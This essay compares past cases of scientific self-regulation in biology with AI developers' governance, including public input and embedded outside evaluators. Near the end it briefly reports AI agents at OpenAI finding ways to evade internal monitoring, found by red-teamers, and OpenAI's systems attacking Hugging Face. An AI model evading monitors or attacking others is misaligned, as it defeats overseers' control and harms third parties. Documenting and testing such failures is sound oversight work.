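In April 1981 David Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, but in December the RAC published a modified version of Baltimore's plan for comment. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, proposed an alternative that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. In February 1982 the RAC chose her version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH issued it in April.

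### Britain's advisory group

Britain offers a rough guide to what might have happened if American scientists had shared control from the start. In 1976 a government working party recommended the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which included representatives of trade unions and the public interest as well as scientists, and judged experiments case by case. The British rules required stricter physical containment than the American ones but were less detailed about weakened organisms.

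From August 1978, British researchers also had a legal duty to notify the group of their plans. The government imposed this duty through regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act, so Parliament did not need to pass a law on recombinant DNA. American officials had no equally convenient statute. Their workplace safety law applied to recognized hazards and significant risks, which made it hard to use against a danger that was still hypothetical. Part of the difference between the countries therefore came from older laws rather than from how democratic their scientists were.

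GMAG allowed research to continue. For example, it approved the protocol for EMBO's mouse-virus test. But its members had little influence over decisions that scientists made internationally. The organizers of the Ascot workshop did not officially invite the group, although the workshop was held in England. EMBO's committee later advised other countries against adopting GMAG's new method of calculating risk, and it opposed special laws on recombinant DNA in West Germany and Denmark.

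Wright found that British policy still converged with American policy after 1978. But the outside members gave the people at risk a part in the decisions, which matters for input legitimacy.

### Did self-regulation survive?

A defender of the biologists can say that self-regulation worked. Congress studied their rules for two years, and the main bills kept the same safety standards. Scientists then revised those standards, probably faster than Congress could have revised a law. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment called the guidelines a reasonable solution and thought the system could be a valuable precedent for other technologies. The office's only major criticism of NIH's decision-making was that the public had played too small a part at the beginning.

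But the system that survived was quite different from the invitation-only meeting at Asilomar. By 1979 a cabinet secretary had chosen many of the RAC's members, and anyone could comment on a proposed change before the committee voted. University biologists obeyed because NIH could take away their grants, which Singer called "a powerful sanction."

Companies apparently followed the rules even though they had no grants to lose, which is the best evidence that restraint could last without that threat. But they also had to consider lawsuits and the possible return of legislation, and they had complied for only a few years.

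The second account fits the events better. Scientists' voluntary restraint lasted about two years, from the moratorium until NIH issued its guidelines. After that, restraint depended on NIH's power to withhold money and, from 1978 on, on a committee that included outsiders. The system's survival also depended on luck. If a laboratory worker had caught a serious disease from an engineered organism in the summer of 1977, the senators would have had a much stronger reason to settle their differences, and Kennedy's commission might well have replaced the biologists' system.

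## Later attempts at scientific restraint: flu viruses, gene editing and mirror life

After the recombinant DNA moratorium, more than thirty years passed before American biologists again joined in publicly halting a line of their own research. Flu researchers announced a pause in January 2012, and *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) called such suspensions "almost unheard of." Scientists have since tried to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies and the creation of bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Each attempt raises the same questions as the 1970s moratorium: who decided, who had no part in the decision, whether researchers complied, and whether politicians let the decision stand.

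### The flu researchers' pause

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. By late 2011 two research teams had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. The US government asked an advisory board on biosecurity to review the teams' papers before two journals published them. The board's 25 voting members came from fields such as microbiology, public health and law enforcement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

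The board first advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. According to Epstein's (2025) *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board reversed this advice in March 2012, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Its members were chosen for their expertise, yet they could not agree on how dangerous the second paper was.

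Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including both papers' main authors, had announced a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They also promised not to experiment during that time with the live altered viruses they already had, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. They acknowledged that an "intense public debate" had prompted the pause. But they proposed a forum where "the scientific community comes together," according to PBS's *Bird flu studies temporarily paused, journals announce*.

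The researchers appear to have kept their promise, and they extended the pause to a year. In January 2013 the same 39 people and one new signer declared it over. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, their letter, acknowledged that the work was "not without risks" but argued that the benefits outweighed them because a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway.

That possibility is a good reason to study the virus, but it does not show that making such a virus in a laboratory prevents more harm than it risks. The people who judged that it did wanted to do the experiments. As at Asilomar, scientists had little need to justify stopping to outsiders, but resuming the work exposed those outsiders to a risk they had not accepted.

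However, the flu researchers did not restart entirely on their own authority. They wrote that the work should resume where governments and institutions had approved it. NIH also discussed draft funding rules with flu researchers from several countries in December 2012 and issued the final rules two months later.

The rules set seven conditions for funding such work. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, allowed researchers to make an enhanced virus only if natural evolution could produce the same virus. A virus that would never evolve naturally could cause an epidemic only by escaping from the research program or through deliberate misuse, so studying it would protect almost nobody. Officials above the funding agency also had to review each proposal, because an agency that wants to pay for a project may not judge its dangers impartially. Maxine Singer had raised a similar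 concern about NIH in 1977.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The recombinant DNA rules survived partly because no serious accident happened while Congress was debating them, but flu researchers were less lucky. In 2014 US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. But in October, when the arrangement that followed the researchers' own pause was less than two years old, the White House stopped funding research likely to make influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

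One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. Another, which included the leaders of the two ferret studies, replied that scientists could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict.

The government commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a private company, sponsored two meetings at the National Academies, asked the biosecurity board for recommendations and took public comments. The pause was to last until a new policy was ready, and the health department adopted one in December 2017. This process gave outsiders more opportunity to object than the flu researchers had given them, but experts still carried out most of it.

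Distrust of such research grew after the Covid-19 pandemic, when people disagreed about whether the virus had come from a laboratory or from animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," which gives a disease-causing organism new and more harmful properties. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, followed on July 20, 2026. It bans federal money for work with any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible, if the work could also seriously harm society. Work that might have such an outcome must go to a new independent review board.

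The ban depends heavily on scientists' honesty. Researchers must decide whether their own projects meet the definition and sign a statement of their conclusion. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements reporting that a project does not meet the definition, and a researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation. Research institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Congress failed to close the same gap in 1978, and according to the policy, closing it now would take a new law.

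Even some scientists who wanted stricter rules have doubts about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for more control, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, quotes both. It also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still frozen that September, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports similar objections from the American Society for Microbiology.

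An elected president has a better claim to input legitimacy than 39 flu researchers, because voters can replace the president's party. But people vote for a president for many reasons. This policy moved control from scientists to politicians while giving the public, including people who live near the laboratories, little part in individual decisions. The national board consists of officials and experts. Each institution's review committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, but the policy only encourages institutions to add someone from the local community. In 1978, by contrast, Califano required at least a fifth of each local committee to come from outside the institution.

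### The gene-editing summit and He Jiankui

Gene-editing researchers made a more deliberate effort to avoid Asilomar's faults. Eighteen people, mainly biologists, held the first discussion in Napa, California, on one day in January 2015. Within three months, two groups of scientists had published calls to refrain from altering embryos that would become children. Guttinger (2017) reports in *Trust in Science* that almost 500 researchers and others met in Washington that December.

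The American, British and Chinese national academies hosted the summit, and David Baltimore chaired it. Its organizers concluded that heritable editing, meaning changes that a child could pass on, would be "irresponsible" until people knew more about its safety and there was "broad societal consensus." The second condition went well beyond what the biologists had conceded in 1975. But nobody specified how to find out whether society agreed, or who would decide.

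Expert committees soon moved ahead without an answer. In 2017 the US academies recommended allowing clinical trials to prevent severe inherited diseases, under strong regulation. A year later Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that both reports called for extensive public participation. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had shifted subtly. Earlier statements forbade heritable editing as long as the risks were unknown, while later ones would permit it once scientists had determined the risks, which left much less room for the public to understand the risks and still reject it.

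On November 25, 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced on YouTube that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edit was meant to make them resistant to it. A few days later, at a second international summit in Hong Kong, he disclosed that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo, according to *Making sense of it all*.

Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. The Hong Kong summit's organizers called the risks too great for clinical trials but, surprisingly, added that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway toward such trials." A group of prominent scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, who co-invented the editing technique, then responded to the same violation by calling for a moratorium on heritable editing, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*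 recounts.

Guttinger had warned a year before the announcement that a pause modeled on Asilomar would not work for embryos. Such a pause assumes that researchers can study a danger without exposing anyone to it. Airlines, for example, could allow electronic devices during takeoff after manufacturers had tested them on planes without passengers. Biologists in 1975 could likewise test weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory. Guttinger argues that edits to human embryos cannot be tested this way because an organism is always developing. Scientists can check an edit in a dish, but they can observe its lifelong effects only in a person who has lived with it.

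### Would public participation have stopped He Jiankui?

A larger or more representative summit would probably not have stopped an experimenter who worked in secret and ignored its conclusions. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* blames weak safeguards, and the weaknesses it lists are failures of enforcement: the international consensus was not legally binding, relied on scientists' good faith, and had no international regulatory framework behind it.

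A rule can lack legitimacy even when scientists obey it. If He Jiankui had obeyed the 2015 statement, the public would still have had little control over who decided when "broad societal consensus" existed, and its complaint against the academies would have been just as strong. If every parliament in the world had debated heritable editing and voted to forbid it, the ban would have been far more legitimate, but a determined scientist could still have broken it if nobody was checking the clinics. By contrast, when eleven unelected biologists asked for a moratorium in 1974, almost everyone complied.

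Public participation might have helped indirectly. When residents of Cambridge examined recombinant DNA research, they added inspections, fines and a duty to report illness. A public inquiry into gene editing might have produced similar rules for fertility clinics, including protection for employees who reported a violation. The experiment also needed parents and medical staff, who might have been quicker to refuse if they had taken part in a serious public discussion. Both effects are plausible, but neither would have been certain to affect this scientist. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others but came too late to protect the children.

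Public objections did stop a different experiment, which Harvard researchers had planned openly. They wanted to release a small amount of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon to study whether particles that reflect sunlight might one day cool the planet. In 2021 they planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents organizations of the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to pursue. The Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight, a Harvard-appointed committee advised waiting, and in 2024 the university announced it had dropped the experiment. The test flight would have endangered almost nobody, so the opponents were mainly disputing the purpose of the research. They could influence the outcome because they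 knew about the plan in advance and the researchers needed a Swedish partner.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Scientists fear it could escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it. If so, it could spread with little to stop it.

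In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe (the count is from CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of them were giving up a goal of their own, as the signers of the 1974 letter had. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. European and Chinese funders had supported related work.

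Scientists have heeded the warning so far, but it has hardly been tested. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), mirror life did not exist in November 2026 and might be ten to thirty years away. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) knew of no group trying to make it. Scientists can easily refrain from something they cannot yet do. They also have little to gain by going ahead, since mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues.

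It is harder to decide which steps toward a mirror organism to allow. Mirror versions of single molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce such molecules more easily, but it would also bring scientists much closer to a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists think nobody should make a mirror ribosome. Others would allow it outside living cells.

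In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) complain that the warning did not settle this. Devaraj and Isaacs had both been invited to join the group that prepared it. They and three scholars of ethics and philosophy agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but they fear that a vague ban could be read as permitting everything short of a complete cell, or as forbidding much of biochemistry. They propose a series of barriers where research would stop while people reconsidered its risks and benefits. They think a good barrier is easy to recognize and marks a difference that people care about. They suggest the mirror ribosome as a possible barrier for now, because anyone who crossed it would know they had.

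Their model is the line between editing cells in an existing patient and making changes that descendants would inherit, which they say has held for fifty years. He Jiankui crossed it, so even a very clear line needs monitoring. But everyone knew immediately that he had crossed it, whereas a vaguer rule would have given him more room to argue.

Devaraj and colleagues also object to leaving such decisions to "self-appointed groups of scientists and bioethicists," and want public deliberation at each barrier. Their own group of five was also self-appointed, but they offer only proposals and leave the choice to others.

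Not all experts accept the size of the danger. The immunologist Perrin complained in a report by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs available. Ireland reports that later computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, while the claim that the bacteria could evade the immune system remains less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher who helped run the simulations, wants laboratory tests that would answer the question without bringing anyone closer to making the organism. Biologists lacked this kind of evidence when they graded their experiments in 1975.

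Official bodies have responded unevenly. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international safeguards well before a mirror organism becomes possible. The American policy of July 2026 put mirror organisms on its list of banned research, in a footnote. But Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against creating them, and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

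Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Ireland that many of the scientists and officials it had spoken to about the subject initially thought self-regulation might be enough. When her colleagues described how a new technology or an international rivalry could change things, many decided that existing controls would not be enough.

The objection that the public had no say is weak against the warning itself, because not making a mirror bacterium exposes nobody to one. It will be much stronger if a small group later decides that the evidence is reassuring enough to proceed, or decides which preliminary work is too risky to allow. Roger Dworkin excused the Asilomar organizers partly because no suitable public body existed. Scientists may have ten years or more to create such a body for mirror life, so they will not be able to use that excuse.

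So far, experts still largely control the process. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an "expert-led" international group to recommend policy, with administrative support from the fund that some of the original signers use to organize discussions. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports that the same fund helped pay for an October 2025 workshop that considered how to involve the public. People who raised an alarm can reasonably pay for discussion of it, but they also gain influence over which questions it covers, as the Napa group did in 2015.

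### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025, organizers from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute tried to show that biologists could do better than the first Asilomar conference. They brought about 300 people to the same conference center, including social scientists, lawyers, artists, campaigners and members of Indigenous communities. About a fifth were younger researchers. People from China and the global South, who were absent in 1975, attended, as did critics of genetic engineering, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

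The agenda was also much wider. Working groups discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells and mirror life, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role in developing biotechnology. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that it had been appropriate for experts to meet alone in 1975, when very few people did such work. He now thought researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

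In the three months after the meeting, participants drafted and endorsed 27 appeals, which they called "entreaties." Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes proposals for safety levels for organisms released outdoors, controls on access to sensitive biological data, and a renewed condemnation of biological weapons. In one appeal, participants opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk.

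Making Science Public points out that the 1975 statement committed the scientists who adopted it, while the appeals mainly ask other people to act. The wider meeting was therefore less open to complaints about who had made the decision, partly because it did not make one. A petition signed by thirty people does not need the public's consent, but it does not protect the public until somebody with authority acts on it.

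Before the discussions were over, CBAN, a Canadian network that campaigns on genetic engineering, joined civil-society groups from around the world in rejecting the meeting as a "closed-door event of screened participants." They argued that it favored people who stood to gain from biotechnology and wanted governments to regulate on the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before anyone has proved harm. Their announcement quoted a call to leave Asilomar in the past from Benjamin Hurlbut, who holds that self-regulation breeds distrust.

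The protesters were only partly right about exclusion, since reporters and critics attended. One critic, Kosmehl, attended on a grant while working for Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, and published a long complaint, *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025). She found that most participants worked in biotechnology and most had trained and lived in the United States, even if they were born elsewhere. People from the global South attended, but she writes that they had no part in organizing the working groups.

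Kosmehl also noticed that participants often worried about the public's lack of trust but rarely asked what had caused it. Some discussions turned into public relations planning. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast." A single remark is weak evidence about 300 people, and the Los Angeles Review of Books describes younger participants who pressed hard on access, fairness and the environment. But Kosmehl's complaint about organization is serious, because the people who set up the working groups had the most influence over what everyone else discussed.

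Despite the broad agenda, the participants did not debate the genetic alteration of human embryos, and they said little about gain-of-function research, although the organizers had specifically raised it. They also skipped gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could wipe out a pest in a region. In 1975 the chairs had ruled awkward subjects out of order. This time participants were free to raise them but mostly chose other subjects. That is a less troubling reason for silence, but the questions remain unanswered.

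### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the anniversary meeting, which made no decision for researchers to obey.

| Case | Who decided | Who had little or no part | Did researchers comply? | What happened politically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu pause, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | People outside the field | Apparently | Government added funding rules, then stopped funding in 2014 |
| US funding controls, 2014–26 | White House and federal agencies, with expert advice | People outside the United States; most Americans, beyond voting and commenting | Funding at stake; private work not covered | Several policies in turn, ending in a ban |
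| Heritable gene editing, 2015–18 | Scientific academies and summit organizers | Most of the public | He Jiankui and associates did not | Condemnation and prosecution after the births |
| Harvard's balloon, 2021–24 | Harvard researchers, with a committee Harvard appointed | Saami people and Swedish groups, at first | Yes; the university dropped the project | Opponents prevailed without a new law |
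| Mirror life, since 2024 | 38 scientists, later joined by funders and official advisers | Most of the public | Nobody is known to be trying | US funding ban, but no law against it |

Voluntary restraint worked best when few people could do the experiment and they depended on the same journals and funders. Gene editing was cheap enough for one team to do in secret. Other violations could go unnoticed if nobody announced them, so the He case is more worrying than a single violation among thousands of scientists might suggest.

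The flu case shows most clearly how politically fragile these arrangements can be. Researchers kept their promise and government rules followed almost at once, but accidents elsewhere overturned the arrangement. The public had taken little part in making the rules, which may have left them with few defenders. This explanation is a guess, because no comparable country tried the same policy with more public participation, and the accidents alone might have been enough to overturn it.

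The dangers also differ too much for a simple count of successes to be informative. An escaped flu virus could infect strangers within weeks. Editing an embryo mainly endangers the resulting child and any descendants, and a vote by other people cannot substitute for the child's consent. Mirror life could threaten nearly everyone, but it does not exist. The Swedish balloon flight posed almost no physical danger. No single rule would be suitably strict for all of these cases.

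These are also the cases that became famous. Some scientists have probably dropped a dangerous idea after a telephone call from a colleague, as Paul Berg did in 1971, but without anyone outside the laboratory hearing of it. If so, private restraint works more often than the public record suggests. The record also omits any violations that scientists kept secret.

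## Do the objections apply to AI developers?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." OpenAI makes ChatGPT and competes with Anthropic, Google and a few other companies to build the most capable AI models. Like the biologists who signed the moratorium letter in 1974, Altman warned the public that his own field might be dangerous. But the biologists paused the experiments that worried them most until they had agreed on precautions, and OpenAI kept building more capable models.

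Executives who have ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war cannot easily deny that it endangers other people, which makes the argument from imposed risk hard for developers to answer. People can refuse to use ChatGPT, but that would not protect them from a large accident, just as not working at Harvard would not have protected Cambridge residents from an accident in its recombinant DNA experiments.

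### The other Asilomar meeting

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars to the conference center where the biologists had met. The participants produced 23 voluntary statements, the Asilomar AI Principles, on how people should develop AI. According to the institute, a principle was included only if at least 90 percent of the participants supported it.

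Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the organizers copied the worst features of the 1975 conference. Attendance was by invitation, and the public could read the results but not influence the agenda. Several well-known critics of the industry were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, apparently by mistake, since other accounts give a little over 100. The smaller number strengthens their objection, because it means an even narrower group wrote principles on behalf of humanity.

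Still, the objection is weaker here than it was in 1975. Unlike the biologists' terms, the AI principles bound nobody and ended no moratorium, and any group may publish its opinions without asking the public. Blue and Hogan's better point is that the principles were among the first of their kind and influenced many later ones. That gave the people at the meeting some power over what others later discussed. The objection applies much more strongly to companies' decisions to train and release models, which are the decisions that expose the public to risk.

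### Asking the public how a model should behave

The developers' best answer is that they have begun to ask the public. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution," a written list of principles for how the model should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see whether ordinary people could write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the experiment. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to suggest principles and vote on one another's suggestions, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

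The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, which overlapped with Anthropic's own list by about half. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

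OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams for experiments in how the public could decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said in advance that the results would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being.

These experiments suggest, as Cambridge did, that people without special training can give useful answers. But the companies asked them how a model should talk to its users, not whether to train a more powerful model, how much testing it needed first, or what result should stop its release. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle, on disability rights, from its experiment to the constitution of its commercial models. The effect was real but small, and Anthropic alone decided to make the change.

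Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this is the usual outcome. They studied 22 documents about three American public agencies that used AI or surveillance technology. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported seeking the community's views at six meetings, but the participants it named were mostly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations. The families whose records went into the scores did not appear as participants in any of the documents.

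Detroit residents did get to speak, and for years a coalition told the city council that the police should not use facial recognition at all. The council recorded the opposition but renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena call this pattern a "legibility trap", in which officials set the categories for recording public comments before anyone has spoken, and an objection to having the system at all fits none of them.

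They found a partial exception in Oakland, California, where the city council must consider a privacy commission's advice before approving any surveillance technology. They trace Oakland's greater success to four conditions. Cambridge had met most of them in 1977, as the table shows.

| Condition | Oakland's surveillance rules | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Anthropic's experiment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
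| Outsiders can refuse | Yes, through the city council | Yes, through the city council | No |
| The overseers are independent of the institution | Yes | Yes | No |
| The institution has to make its case | Yes | Partly: laboratories had to submit proposals and safety manuals | No |
| Review continues afterward | Yes, every year | Yes, through visits by a city committee | No |

Three cases about public agencies are limited evidence about companies, and Pandey and Saxena chose them because they differed. They say a well-designed exercise that held an agency to account without legal power behind it would prove them wrong, but they found none in earlier research. Even legal power is not always enough. Oakland's nine commissioners were volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commissioners had requested.

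A company could reply that 1,000 people on a website have no mandate to run it, any more than the Future of Life Institute's guests did. This is a fair reason not to make such an exercise binding, but it also means that the exercise cannot give consent to a risk on the public's behalf. That consent would have to come from a body with authority over the company, and developers can hardly say they welcome such a body if they also lobby to weaken it.

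### Berg's warning

Paul Berg doubted that self-government would work for an industry. In his 2008 essay, which Blue and Hogan quote, Berg advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the wider public as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominated the research, he wrote, "it will simply be too late."

By that standard, it was too late for AI well before 2023. Most of the biologists at Asilomar worked at universities or public institutes, and even they had to worry about a pending patent. The people who know most about the strongest AI models work for the companies that sell them, and many own shares in them. The shortage of disinterested experts that Sheldon Krimsky feared in biotechnology is worse in AI, because outsiders cannot study an unreleased model without its owner's permission.

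Developers may still judge the risks honestly, and a serious accident would hurt their business. But as with the biologists, nobody outside can check their judgment. Their best answer to the charge of self-interest is therefore to give outsiders enough access to check it.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI developers at first gave outside evaluators only limited access. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey of AI companies, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, OpenAI reported that evaluators could publish freely about models already on the market but needed its approval to publish the results of tests done before release. OpenAI also had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into the safety reports it published with its models.

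This changed in September 2026, after OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access."

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff work at the company, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to leave out confidential details. Other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

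Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only report.

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors, each with a separate agreement. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI. The terms for Apollo and Transluce come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

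| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
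| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. However, Transluce takes no payment, and its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

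Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

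The lack of standards does not excuse the gap between what Altman promised and what OpenAI delivered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the fairest assessment. He welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of the promise. He also suspects that one of the four, Goodfire, is closer to a contractor than an assessor, because it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

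Anthropic's more generous terms have already been tested. On November 5, METR published its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

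That reason may well be sound, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could be dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason. Readers cannot tell which motive mattered more, so they have to trust METR as they once had to trust the biologists. They are still better off than in 1975, because METR did not build the models and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

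METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic, which sets itself early warning thresholds, levels of ability that should prompt more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of these thresholds. Nobody at Asilomar could have read the organizers' private papers and then published such a judgment.

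Outside testing can also change what a company does. In October METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways AI agents inside OpenAI could avoid its monitoring, and found several. They also learned that the company was not monitoring an important stage of training. OpenAI now monitors that stage for its most capable models.

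Evaluators' funding remains a weak point. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consulting company, to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little to gain from alarming them. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

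### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with limited access depends heavily on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement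 on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and decided the penalty. A company needs rules about confidential information, and safety researchers can break them like anyone else. But the episode shows why people distrust self-regulation even when the regulator may have acted properly. It has probably made other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

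Google had earlier fired two AI ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after similar disputes. Blue and Hogan cite the firings as evidence that good principles do little to change how companies behave. Legal protection for employees who report a danger would help more than another set of principles, because it would still apply when the company thought the employee was wrong.

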